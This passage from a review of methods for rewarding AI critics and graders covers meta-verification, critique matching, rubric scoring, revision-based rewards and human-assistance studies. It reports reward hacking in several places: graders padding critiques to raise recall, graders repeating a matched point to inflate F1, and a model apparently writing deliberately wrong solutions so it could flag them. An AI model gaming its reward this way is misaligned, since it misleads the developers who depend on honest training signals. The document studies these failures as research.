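4. If no analysis reports a legitimate fault, the proof gets 1. Proofs that fit neither rule are discarded or sent to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely. It works because many attempts can find a fault that one attempt usually misses. If the verifier finds a given gap 20% of the time, at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it 97% of the time. Checking a reported fault is also easier than finding one, which is the reason for using critiques at all.

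The last step fails if the verifier never detects some kind of error. A proof with that error gets a perfect score however many attempts the verifier makes, and the next verifier learns from that label to accept the error. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks found good agreement between the automatic labels and expert judgement, but they give no figure, and average agreement could be good even if the verifier always misses a rare kind of error.

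### Using a person's critique as the reference

Meta-verification needs experts to rate the grader's critiques, but Wang and colleagues wanted to use critiques that people had already written. To choose a reward, they took 49 of the grader's critiques from HelpSteer3 pairs, labelled each by hand as correct or incorrect, and tested how often automatic methods gave the same label. One method asked a language model whether the critique was right. The others had the model list the points in the grader's critique and in the human one, either all points or only the core arguments, and measure their overlap by F1.

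| Model doing the checking | Asked directly | Overlap of all points | Overlap of core points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 | 42 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 | 38 of 49 | 42 of 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 | 37 of 49 | 36 of 49 |

They chose GPT-5 mini with core points because it was cheap and nearly as accurate as the best combinations. The choice rests on only 49 examples. Labelling 42 of them correctly is compatible with a true accuracy from about 73% to 93%, and restricting the comparison to core points made a difference of at most four examples for each model. The benefit of comparing with a human critique is much clearer, especially for the two cheaper models.

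The grader receives −1 for an output in the wrong format, 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right verdict, and 1 + λ for a right verdict whose critique overlaps with the human critique by more than 0.5. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the critique counts. The grader gets no bonus for a critique when its verdict is wrong, because critiques that came with wrong verdicts were almost always flawed too. When the researchers allowed the bonus for wrong verdicts, average accuracy fell slightly, from 63.4% to 62.8%, and the critiques stopped improving late in training.

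Only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs in the main training set, or 22%, came with human critiques. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained MetaRM, a copy of the grader whose last layer outputs a number. MetaRM takes the question, the two answers and the grader's critique as input, and is trained by regression to predict the reward the critique would have received if a human critique had been available. On pairs without a human critique, a correct verdict receives a reward of 1, plus any amount by which MetaRM's prediction exceeds 1.

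In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave the critique bonus on half of the HelpSteer3 pairs and rewarded only the verdict on the other half. The grader did worse than one that never received the bonus, which the researchers attribute to conflicting reward signals.

MetaRM gets worse at scoring a grader as the grader's writing changes, so Wang and colleagues update it at every step. The grader first writes critiques for pairs that have human critiques. The human critiques show what MetaRM should have predicted, and MetaRM learns from them before it scores the other pairs. In the smaller experiment, one grader's average accuracy was 54.9% with a frozen MetaRM and 55.5% with continual updating, and another's was 62.7% and 63.6%. These gains are small, and updating too aggressively removed them. Relying on MetaRM alone, without checking the verdict, gave the first grader its best average,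 but the second grader's score on RewardBench 2 fell from 52% to 36%.

The grader trained with the bonus used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs on the HelpSteer3 validation set, compared with 1,633 for one trained on verdicts alone. It called answers "incorrect" or "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" or "clear" less often. The researchers then used each grader to train a chatbot. Four language models judged the results, preferring the first grader's chatbot in 52% of comparisons and the second's in 39%. The first chatbot's answers were also shorter, so the judges were not simply favoring longer answers. Scoring the critiques made each training step 26% slower for the smaller grader and 17% slower for the larger one.

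### How graders exploited the comparison

Wang and colleagues had first measured overlap by recall, the share of the human's points that the grader's critique contains. On the 49 examples, recall with all points was the most accurate method, matching 46 labels when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the checking. But when they used recall as the training reward, the grader learned to make too many points, because an extra point could raise recall but never lower it. The reward rose while benchmark accuracy fell, which is another case of overoptimisation.

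F1 should prevent this, because irrelevant points lower precision. But after long training, the grader learned to raise the reward by repeating the same criticism. Suppose a critique makes three points and one matches the human's, so precision is 33%. If the grader states the matching point four more times and the checking model counts every repetition, precision rises to five out of seven, or 71%. The critiques grew extremely long, and the verdicts got worse even as the critique reward climbed. The researchers then told the checking model to look for repetition first. This closes that particular loophole, but the fix depended on someone noticing that the outputs looked strange.

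### Right for the right reasons

*R-Align* uses a stricter reward. The grader earns 1 if its verdict is right and its critique gives the same deciding reasons as a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. Most of the training data had no human critiques, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3 it summarised the annotators' comments, and for the other datasets it saw only which answer people had preferred and had to infer why. During training, GPT-OSS-120B, a cheaper open model, checked whether the grader's reasons matched the reference.

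The researchers trained two sizes of grader with this reward and two with the ordinary reward for verdicts, then tested them on three benchmarks. For the 14-billion-parameter grader on HelpSteer3, the results were:

| Training | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with flawed critiques |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Rewarded for verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Rewarded for verdicts with matching reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% |

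Rewarding graders only for their verdicts made them more accurate but made their reasons worse. The share of flawed critiques rose in five of the six combinations of grader and benchmark, and fell by about one percentage point in the sixth. This is the clearest evidence that the usual training can encourage bad critiques as well as leave them uncorrected.

Part of the improvement from the stricter reward may come from learning to explain preferences the way Gemini 3 Pro does, because Gemini wrote the references for both training and testing and also judged the test critiques. On 53 HelpSteer3 cases, people checked whether the grader's reasons matched the reference and largely agreed with Gemini (an F1 of 0.90), but they didn't check whether the reference was right. The chatbots trained with these graders provide more independent evidence. With the 14-billion-parameter graders, the chatbot's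 average score on eight tests rose from 53.9 to 61.7 after training with the stricter grader, and to 59.4 after training with the ordinary one.

### Rubrics learned from critiques

Li and colleagues' system, EnGRICH, identifies which points a grader's critique missed. A single judgement of whether two critiques match, or a single number from MetaRM, doesn't include that information. EnGRICH's scorer, MetaCritic, has two parts. The first reads the question and the two answers and writes a rubric of one to five specific points that a good critique should make, such as "Response A reuses the same inner list n times". The second reads the grader's critique and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect.

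If m points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

The score combines a precision of m / (m + e) with a recall of m / (m + u + e). Suppose a rubric has five points, and the critique matches three (m), misses one (u) and gets one wrong (e). Precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5, and the score is 6/9, or 0.67. If the critique had left out the point it got wrong, the score would be 6/8, or 0.75. This gives a grader some reason to leave out a point it is unsure about.

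However, the formula counts only points in the rubric. If the grader invents a fault that the rubric doesn't mention, precision and recall stay the same, whereas Wang and colleagues' F1 would fall. EnGRICH therefore protects less against hallucinated problems than the word "precision" suggests. The grader gets credit from the score only if its verdict is right, which should discourage inventions that lead it to the wrong verdict, but the score doesn't penalize inventions that leave the verdict right. In practice, the critiques were about as long as the other graders', so the training doesn't seem to have encouraged much padding.

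The rubric writer first learns from 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, for which another language model had turned the human critiques into lists of points. It then continues to learn while the grader trains. The grader writes several critiques of the same pair, and each new rubric scores all of them. On pairs with human critiques, the correct order puts right verdicts above wrong ones, then sorts critiques with the same verdict by how well they cover the human's points. On the other 48,000 pairs, only the verdicts determine the order. A rubric earns more when its scores agree with this order, according to

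average of ln [1 / (1 + e^−(q₁ − q₂))]

where q₁ is the score of the critique that should rank higher and q₂ the score of the other. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed. EnGRICH therefore does train on pairs of critiques, but no person ever compared them.

The rubric also helps when every critique of a pair leads to the wrong verdict. All the critiques then earn 0, so none is better than the group's average and GRPO provides no training signal. EnGRICH picks one of these critiques, shows the grader which points the critique missed or got wrong, and asks for a revision without revealing the right verdict. If the revised verdict is right, the revision replaces the original, and the grader is trained on the contrast between the revision and the other critiques.

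| Grader | Verdicts only | MetaRM | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| Gemma3-12B | 67.4% | 67.2% | 70.3% |

Averaged over seven tests, EnGRICH beats MetaRM by about three points with both models, while MetaRM does no better than rewarding verdicts alone. Wang and colleagues had found a gain of nearly two points from MetaRM, but they trained it on three times as many human critiques and used different base models. Li and colleagues also ran the comparison themselves, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than someone else's. The results suggest that a single predicted number is a fragile way to use human critiques, though it may still work in some settings.

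Much of EnGRICH's gain comes from scoring critiques. Without the Keypoint-F1 reward, the Gemma grader's average fell from 70.3% to 68.2%, and the share of its correct verdicts with flawed critiques rose from 17.1% to 25.8%. Removing the guided revisions lowered the average by only one point. It is again hard to tell how good the critiques are in absolute terms. Only 17% of the full grader's correct verdicts had flawed critiques, but on a second measure, the F1 agreement between its critiques and human ones was just 19%. GPT-5.5 was the judge for both measures, so the difference comes from their definitions.

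### What changes when nobody compares the critiques

Shao and colleagues had experts rate single analyses against a written standard. None of these systems uses people's preferences between two critiques, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT. Like the yes-or-no labels that Saunders and colleagues collected, the ratings allow an expert to reject every analysis of a proof, and they are comparable from one proof to the next. The fixed scale also makes it meaningful to multiply R_meta by the other terms. The ratings have a similar drawback to the labels, since two analyses that both deserve 1 get the same score even if one is far clearer.

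HelpSteer3's annotators wrote their own critiques without seeing the grader's, so a confident but false claim from the grader could not persuade them. This removes one of the main dangers of preference training, which is that raters reward an invented fault when they don't check it. A human-written critique can also be reused as the reference for thousands of new critiques, including those written late in training, whereas a comparison of four critiques is direct evidence about only those four.

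A grader scored by its overlap with a human critique can get credit only for what the human noticed. If it finds a subtle bug that the annotator overlooked, the bug counts as an irrelevant point at best. Saunders and colleagues saw the same limit in training by imitation. Matching written critiques therefore undermines part of the reason for training critics, which was to find faults that people miss. Meta-verification can still reward finding these faults, because an expert can confirm a fault after reading about it. Matching suits chatbot answers, where a careful reader can see most of the deciding faults, better than it suits difficult proofs or code.

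These rewards also contain little information about what readers like. A critique that covers all the right points in a confusing order gets the same Keypoint-F1 as one that covers them clearly. This matters less when a grader's output mainly goes to another program, but a developer who wants to help human reviewers would need to know which critiques those reviewers find useful.

### Proof graders in later practice

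Recent models still often reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, one of them at two settings, to check 888 proofs in university-level mathematics. Experts had marked and explained the errors in each proof. On average, the models rejected 57% of the invalid proofs, but only 45% with an explanation that agreed with the expert's. About a fifth of the correct rejections had an unsound or incomplete explanation. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% for the right reasons, so a quarter of its correct rejections had a flawed explanation.

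Scores on valid proofs hardly changed, which makes sense because a grader that accepts a proof doesn't have to name a fault. The problem that Shao and colleagues identified is therefore concentrated in rejections, as they expected. A model checked whether the explanations agreed, but it was given the expert's analysis, and its decisions matched people's 96.7% of the time.

Kong and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward in training. On 94 held-out proofs, a grader rewarded only for its verdicts scored 66.4 on a measure that balances accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, and one rewarded for its explanation as well scored 69.0. This test counts only verdicts, so it avoids the circularity in the rise from 0.85 to 0.96. The result suggests that better explanations can lead to better verdicts, but a difference of 2.6 points on 94 proofs is weak evidence. The researchers later made a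 much larger gain by correcting an excess of invalid proofs in the training data. The score was 66.4 after they added a batch of harder examples, and it rose to 79.1 after they added about 1,200 repaired proofs.

Developers have also begun to drop parts of Shao and colleagues' method. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe how NVIDIA trained its Nemotron models for the 2026 olympiad. They largely copied that method's reward for writing proofs but removed the part for self-assessment, so only the proof's quality counted. One of their models learned meta-verification by imitation instead. Its 414,890 training examples included 236,360 of a model checking a proof and 52,016 of a model checking an assessment of a proof.

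During the competition, the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements by two of the models gave it full marks. In a test on 300 difficult proofs, this rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect ones, while the individual models, each judging eight times, accepted between 4.5% and 31.6%. The rule also rejected 81% of the correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues tolerated these rejections because a rejected proof could be refined or submitted later, whereas accepting an incorrect one ended the search.

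The system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the threshold for a gold medal. Its own graders had estimated about 32, as did a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 that graded the proofs afterwards. The whole discrepancy came from two problems on which the official graders gave only one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a blind spot that the models share. In their development tests, one accepted proof relied on a false symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample refuted its conclusion. All three Nemotron models had still given the proof full marks eight times out of eight. Meta-verification would not have helped with that proof, because it checks the faults that a grader reports, and the graders had reported none.

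## Rewards for critiques that do not come from human preferences

A critique of code can earn a reward without a person reading it. A model revises the code using the critique, and the critique gets 1 if the new code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If a critique of `n_lists` explains the shared list and the revised function returns separate lists, the critique was useful even if a rater would have disliked it.

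### Letting tests decide

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* introduced CTRL, a critic trained this way. The critic and the model that wrote and revised the code both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model. Only the critic changed during training, so any increase in reward had to come from its critiques. The training set contained 18,820 competitive programming problems with tests.

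The untrained model's critiques rarely led to a fix, which left little to reinforce. The researchers therefore ran each program first and gave the model a hint based on the result, such as the error message from a failed test. They then trained the critic to imitate the critiques written with hints, without seeing the hints. After that, they trained it with GRPO on the results of the revisions. They had also tried PPO, but its second network was bad at predicting which critiques would work, and training was unstable.

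The table shows the results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, after one revision. All figures are percentages of all problems.

| Critique from | Solved | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained model | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| CTRL after imitation only | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
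| CTRL after reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| Untrained model shown the test results | 11.8% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

Nearly two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning came from breaking fewer working programs. The finished critic, which saw no test results, helped as much as an untrained model that did see them. After five rounds of critique and revision, the share of solved problems reached 16.2%, about twice the original figure.

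The gains were smaller on two other tests, and they did not always hold when a different model revised the code. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the code, CTRL raised its CodeContests score from 20.6% to 23.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent problems, GPT-4o scored 33.4% with CTRL's critiques and 35.4% with the untrained model's.

This reward requires a task with a reliable check, which even coding tasks don't always have. The buggy version passes a test that only compares `n_lists(3)` with three empty lists. With that test, a critic that correctly explained the bug would earn no more than one that approved the function. For a history essay or a plan for a new product, there is usually no test to run.

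A reward based on revisions can also be high when the critique is partly false or vague. The earlier critique, for example, explains the shared list but falsely claims that the function crashes when n is zero. The reviser could fix the list, add a needless check for zero and pass every test, so the critic would lose no reward for the false claim. A strong reviser might even fix the function after a vague warning that the lists may not work correctly.

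The critic could also earn the reward by solving the problem and describing the solution, without finding the fault in the existing code. Programs revised with CTRL's critiques were much less similar to the originals than those revised with the untrained model's critiques (average similarity of 0.31, compared with 0.48). The researchers think this shows CTRL is more likely to recommend major changes. That may be right, but a critic that partly solved the problems itself would produce the same pattern.

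### Helpful critics with poor judgement

A critic also has to decide whether an answer needs changing. CTRL learned little about this from the revisions. Its score for telling passing programs from failing ones rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during imitation, when the examples reflected the true test results. Reinforcement learning then raised it only to 69.1.

*Critique-RL* examined the problem by testing three rewards with a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The first gave 1 for a correct revised answer. The second subtracted the original answer's correctness from the first reward, which doesn't change how critiques of the same answer rank. The third gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, but only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right.

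To see how the third reward changes the incentives, suppose that urging a revision fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 50% of right ones, and that the critic believes an answer is right with probability p. If every correct revised answer earns 1, urging a change pays when

0.3(1 − p) > 0.5p

which means p has to be below 37.5%. If keeping a right answer earns only 0.2, the right-hand side falls to 0.1p and the threshold rises to 75%. A critic that was 70% sure the answer was right should then still tell the reviser to change it.

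The experiments fit this. With the first two rewards, the critic learned to protect right answers but fixed few additional wrong ones. With the third, it fixed more wrong answers but did not learn to leave right ones alone. In each case it got better at recognising one kind of answer and worse at recognising the other. Yet the 37.5% threshold is best for accuracy in this example, so the first reward's incentive is sound. The difficulty is that the critic has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it learns to do this only indirectly, from what another model does with its critique.

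The remedy was to train in two stages. In the first, the critic earned 1 when its verdict on the original answer was correct, and the revision didn't count. In the second, it was paid for a correct revision plus a weighted amount for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic. These are the results on MATH, a test of competition mathematics:

| Critic's training | Revised answers correct, 3B | Verdicts correct, 3B | Revised answers correct, 7B | Verdicts correct, 7B |
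|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – | 45.7% | – |
| Imitation | 44.2% | 66.5% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Revisions only (CTRL's method) | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Two stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |

Rewarding accurate verdicts seems to matter more than separating the stages. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the 3-billion-parameter critic's verdicts were still 79.7% accurate, because the second stage also rewards them, and the share of correct revised answers fell by only one percentage point. The two-stage critic also made better suggestions. When the researchers told the system which original answers were wrong, so that the critic's verdict no longer mattered, it still scored 53.3%, compared with 50.2% for CTRL's method.

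When bad criticism turns a right answer wrong, the reviser is partly at fault, because it could have ignored the criticism. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained answering models to respond better to stock criticism that was sometimes supportive and sometimes hostile. The reward was 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −1 for abandoning a right one and −0.1 for staying wrong. Rewarding only the final answer had brought little improvement, since it can encourage needless changes along with useful corrections. When a critic is rewarded for the revised answer, its reward also depends on how well the reviser judges criticism.

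### Lucky verdicts and lucky revisions

Rewarding correct verdicts also rewards lucky guesses, a problem that affects automatic graders too. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used revisions to reduce this problem in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. They call writing several critiques of one solution a second-order rollout. A critique with a correct verdict earned a reward of 0.7, even if the error it reported did not exist.

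The model revised its solution once after each critique, so that the reward could distinguish good critiques from lucky ones. When the revision was correct, the critique earned another 0.7 for having called the original solution wrong, or 0.1 for having called it right. An invented error is less likely to lead to a correct revision, so sound critiques should earn more on average. The extra reward improved both the model's solutions and its verdicts.

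However, the published formula penalizes a false alarm only slightly if the revision is still correct. A critique that wrongly rejects a correct solution then earns 0.7, compared with 0.8 for approving it. The penalty is large only when the false alarm leads to an incorrect revision, so a reviser that ignores false alarms removes most of it.

In the same project, the researchers also found that a model could cheat the reward for verdicts. When they trained the model only to criticise, using solutions it had just written, it seemed to learn to write wrong solutions on purpose and then call them wrong. Training on a fixed set of solutions prevented this.

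A revision is a noisy test of a critique. Suppose a good critique leads to a correct revision 40% of the time and a poor one 10% of the time. With one revision each, the good critique scores higher in 36% of cases, the poor one scores higher in 6%, and they tie in 58%. With five revisions each, the good critique scores higher in 79% of cases, the poor one in 6%, and they tie in the rest. Using five revisions instead of one mostly turns ties into useful comparisons, but it takes five times as much compute.

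Averaging can't help when a good critique requires more than the reviser can do. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* describes two models' critiques of the same martial-arts story. The larger model's critique scored 9.00 for quality and the smaller model's scored 8.33. The larger model's critique called for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, rivalry, climax and ending, but the 8-billion-parameter writer carried out only isolated pieces of it. A judge model scored how well the writer followed each critique, giving 3.50 for the larger model's and 8.75 for the smaller model's, which suggested more modest changes.

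Answers can also improve without a useful critique. On a writing test, the same writer's revisions scored 0.97 points above the originals with no critique, 0.55 points above with a critique of a different text, and 2.78 points above with a trained critic's critique of the right text. About a third of the last improvement would probably have happened without the critique, but a reward for improvement credits the critic with all of it.

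Luck may be a smaller problem in mathematics, where vague encouragement rarely produces the right answer. GPT-4o examined 600 of the *Critique-RL* critic's critiques that had preceded successful corrections and rated 93.3% of them as high quality. The sample excluded failed revisions, so it can't show how many good critiques preceded them.

### Preferences made by models

Developers can keep the pairwise training used for CriticGPT and have models make the comparisons. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this with a method called MultiCritique. Four language models each criticised the same 32,100 answers, listing each fault separately. GPT-4 then sorted every reported fault into one of seven quality categories and merged the sound ones into a fifth critique of each answer.

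Each category of mistake carries penalty points, and a critique's total measures how bad it is. The merged critique automatically gets zero points. Two critiques of the same answer form a training pair if their totals differ by more than 5.

GPT-4's sorting is sometimes wrong, so Lan and colleagues checked each pair of critiques by comparing the revisions they led to. Four small models each revised the answer eight times per critique, for a total of 32 revisions. An existing reward model scored the revisions, except in mathematics, where the researchers checked the final answers. They kept a pair only if the preferred critique's revisions also did better on average. They trained a critique reward model on the remaining 19,700 pairs, then trained the critic against it with PPO.

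No person compared any critiques, although human annotators had defined the categories and set their penalty points. The results depended heavily on the filter:

| Critic | Critique quality (1–10) | Quality of revisions (1–10) | Revised mathematics and code correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.71 | 5.78 | 19.3% |
| Trained on unfiltered pairs | 4.84 | 5.99 | 18.8% |
| Trained on filtered pairs | 6.07 | 6.33 | 19.3% |

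Training on unfiltered pairs made the critiques worse than they were before training. The penalty system may be partly responsible, because it counts only mistakes in the faults a critique reports. A critique that reports very little gets few penalty points, no matter how much it misses. Critiques that miss serious faults should lead to poor revisions, so the filter can catch those pairs.

Even with the filter, the critic did not help models solve more mathematics and programming problems, where answers can be checked. This is a good reason to doubt that it became much better at finding errors. GPT-4 gave both quality scores and had also helped decide which critiques to prefer, so part of the rise from 5.71 to 6.07 may reflect its preferences.

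### Preferred critiques and preferred revisions

Yu and colleagues compared the two signals more directly. In their method, refinement-oriented critique optimisation (RCO), a model reads a critique and revises an answer five times. A 72-billion-parameter judge compares each revision with the original answer twice, once in each order. The critique's reward is the share of these ten comparisons that the revisions win, with ties counting as half a win.

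For comparison, they trained other critics on the same judge's preferences between the critiques themselves. They started from five models and tested the critics by having GPT-4 compare revised answers with the originals. RCO raised the revisions' win rate by 8 to 15 points for every starting model. With training on preferences between critiques, the change ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 10.

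With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 critic, revised answers on MATH were correct 25.4% of the time before training, 21.9% after training on preferences between critiques, and 32.3% after RCO. RCO makes many more judgements per critique, but it kept a clear lead when the researchers reduced the number of revisions to one. This judge therefore gave better guidance by comparing answers than by comparing critiques, though we can't infer from the experiment how a critic trained on people's preferences would have done.

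People did judge the finished critics, on 200 answers. The table shows how often they preferred RCO's side minus how often they preferred the other side:

| RCO compared with | Lead in critiques | Lead in revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B critic | 31.0 points | 22.5 points |
| 8B critic trained on preferences between critiques | 8.5 points | 20.5 points |
| Untrained 70B critic | 50.5 points | 19.5 points |

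People preferred RCO's critiques to the preference-trained critic's by only 8.5 points, but to the 70-billion-parameter model's by 50.5. Yet the revisions based on these two critics' critiques both trailed RCO's by similar amounts. Each lead is uncertain by 10 to 12 points, which is too little to explain the difference between 8.5 and 50.5.

The reasons people gave may explain this result. The preference-trained critic was often thorough, but its suggestions were vague and it sometimes reported faults that weren't there. A reader can value a thorough analysis that a model cannot use to improve an answer. The reviser was also an old 7-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might have improved its answers more with the same critiques.

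This is evidence that people's preferences and the results of revision only partly match. RCO's critiques led in both columns overall, but how much people preferred one critic's work was a poor guide to how much better the revisions would be.

### Three rewards for the same critic

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (August 2026) compares three rewards on creative writing and research reports, where no test can settle which answer is better. An 8-billion-parameter critic wrote four critiques of each text, and a writer of the same size revised the text after each one. A 120-billion-parameter judge then supplied one of these rewards:

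- **Critique quality:** the judge sees the critique and the original text, but not the revision, and scores six qualities of the critique.
- **Improvement:** the judge compares the original with the revision without seeing the critique. A better revision earns 1, an equal one 0.5 and a worse one 0.
- **Both together:** the judge sees everything and scores from 1 to 10 whether the critique found a real weakness, the writer followed it and that weakness improved.

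The researchers first measured the revisions directly. They then trained the writer on revisions made with each critic and tested it without a critic. Higher scores are better, except for contradicted points.

| Measure | Original writer | Critique quality | Improvement | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench, direct revision | 72.33 | 74.23 | 74.44 | **75.11** |
| WritingBench, trained writer | 72.33 | 75.18 | 75.63 | **75.96** |
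| HelloBench, open questions | 34.86 | 35.51 | 35.35 | **36.48** |
| HelloBench, creative text | 39.14 | 49.75 | 45.14 | **53.78** |
| Research reports, key points covered | 71.93% | 74.19% | 74.37% | **75.21%** |
| Research reports, key points contradicted | 1.15% | 1.14% | 1.12% | **1.09%** |
| Research reports, quality | 81.89 | 82.32 | 82.38 | **82.63** |

The reward based on judging the critique and the revision together scored highest on every measure. Of the two simpler rewards, the one for improvement scored slightly higher on most measures, while the one for critique quality scored higher on HelloBench, where scores varied by two to four points between repeated runs of the same writer.

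The combined reward has a consistent but mostly small advantage, and part of that advantage may come from the reward's finer scale. The improvement reward has only three values. If 80% of revisions beat the original, all four critiques of a text earn 1 about 41% of the time, and these ties give GRPO no training signal. A ten-point scale would produce fewer ties even if the judge ignored the critique. Testing a ten-level improvement reward would show how much of the advantage comes from having the judge consider the critique as well as the revision.

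Models also provided all the scores in the table. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the judge on 77.9% of the pairs of critiques that both ranked, so the combined reward doesn't just reflect one model's quirks. People compared some of the trained writers on 50 prompts. They preferred the writer trained with the combined reward on 35 prompts and the one trained with an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic on 7. But they didn't compare the three rewards with each other, so no human judgments support the table's ranking yet.

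### Choosing between outcomes and preferences

Outcomes are a better reward than human preferences when a program will use the critique and a reliable check exists. With outcome rewards, a critic gets credit for finding a fault that no rater would have noticed, and a confident tone doesn't affect the results of a test suite. Developers can also score each new version of the critic without more human labelling. *Critique-RL* gives good reason to add a reward for the critic's verdict, which takes almost no work to compute once the correct answer is known.

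When a task has no correct answer to check against, a reward for revisions still depends on preferences, because a person or a model has to judge whether the revision is better. *Critique-RL* also trained a critic for news summaries, using a reward model for ordinary answers in place of correct answers. The average score of the revised summaries rose from 19.94 with an untrained critic to 20.81 with the trained one. The same reward model scored the summaries in both training and testing, so the critic may only have learned what that model scores highly.

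If a model will do the revising, asking people to judge the revised answers is probably better than asking them to judge the critiques, since the critiques people prefer may not be the ones that help the model most. Each critique would then need several revisions to average out random variation in revision quality.

Asking people about the critiques themselves makes the most sense when people will read them. CriticGPT's readers were judging code, and a false claim that a reviser could safely ignore might waste ten minutes of their time. People also need to follow the explanation and to know when an answer is sound, but a sound answer gives a reviser nothing to improve. A critic trained on revisions adapts to its reviser rather than to human readers. In the August 2026 experiments, the 8-billion-parameter writer improved by 3.63 points with a critic trained for it and by 2.29 with one trained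 for a smaller model. People probably differ from either writer much more than the writers differ from each other.

Human preferences reflect raters' biases and unchecked mistakes, so outcomes are useful even for a critic that people will read. Developers could apply MultiCritique's filter to human comparisons and review the pairs in which the preferred critique led to worse revisions. Discarding those pairs automatically would be a mistake, because some raters will have preferred a critique for making no false claims, and that benefit would not appear in the revisions if the reviser ignores false claims.

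## Whether preferred critiques lead to better judgements of answers

For a developer training a chatbot, a critique that readers like is useful only if it helps improve the chatbot's answers. It should help raters notice faults they would have missed, which should make their labels more accurate, and a model trained on those labels should write better answers. Any of these steps can fail even if the one before it succeeds. For example, a rater who finds five extra trivial faults may still choose the worse answer.

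### Finding more faults

Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to write down every fault they could find in a summary. In half of the tasks, the labeller also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, sorted by helpfulness score, and could adopt any of them with a click. The critiques helped labellers find about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. Most of the extra faults were minor, but some were serious. For model-written summaries, the critiques raised the share in which labellers found any fault from 54% to 78%, and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

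Labellers edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, so they may just have accepted whatever the critic suggested. To check this, the people who had written deliberately misleading summaries looked for their planted flaws among the faults that labellers reported. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the improvement is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 18 points.

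The writers also accepted 71% of the assisted labellers' criticisms as valid, almost the same as the 73% for labellers working alone. Assisted labellers wrote more criticisms, so the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. These figures imply that the number of invalid ones rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a review form that CriticGPT had already filled in. The contractors mainly filtered its comments, often keeping them unchanged or deleting them, and less often rewording them or adding their own. The resulting critiques were much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems than CriticGPT's. However, contractors working alone reported the fewest false problems.

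OpenAI said that people with CriticGPT's help outperform people without it 60% of the time. This figure appears to be the share of comparisons (60.4%) in which other contractors preferred the assisted critique. It doesn't measure how often the reviewer reached the right verdict on the code.

Both experiments compared people who had critiques with people who had none. Neither included a control group that had critiques from a critic readers liked less. The experiments are good evidence that critiques help people find faults, but they don't show that preferred critiques help more than others.

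### From found faults to correct verdicts

In RLHF, a label usually records which of two answers is better, so the most relevant test is whether critiques help people choose. Saunders and colleagues first tested this, treating the pooled verdict of five unassisted people as correct. Human-written critiques made a single labeller significantly better at comparing summaries, but model-written critiques gave only small improvements that were within the noise. They then switched to counting faults, because comparisons needed much more labelling to show any effect. The well-known 50% gain therefore comes from the task on which they expected assistance to be easiest to measure.

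McAleese and colleagues ran a similar test on competition programming, where a test suite determines which program is correct. Contractors saw two solutions to a problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy. Contractors did much worse on the harder problems, which left plenty of room for a better critic to help.

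The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computation. They had to sample many solutions to find problems on which people struggled to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. If ChatGPT solves a problem only once in 200 attempts, a critic of similar ability that reads a failing program once is unlikely to understand the problem well enough to see what went wrong. The test used an early critic, one critique per solution and no search, so it provides little evidence about how well a stronger critic would do with more attempts.

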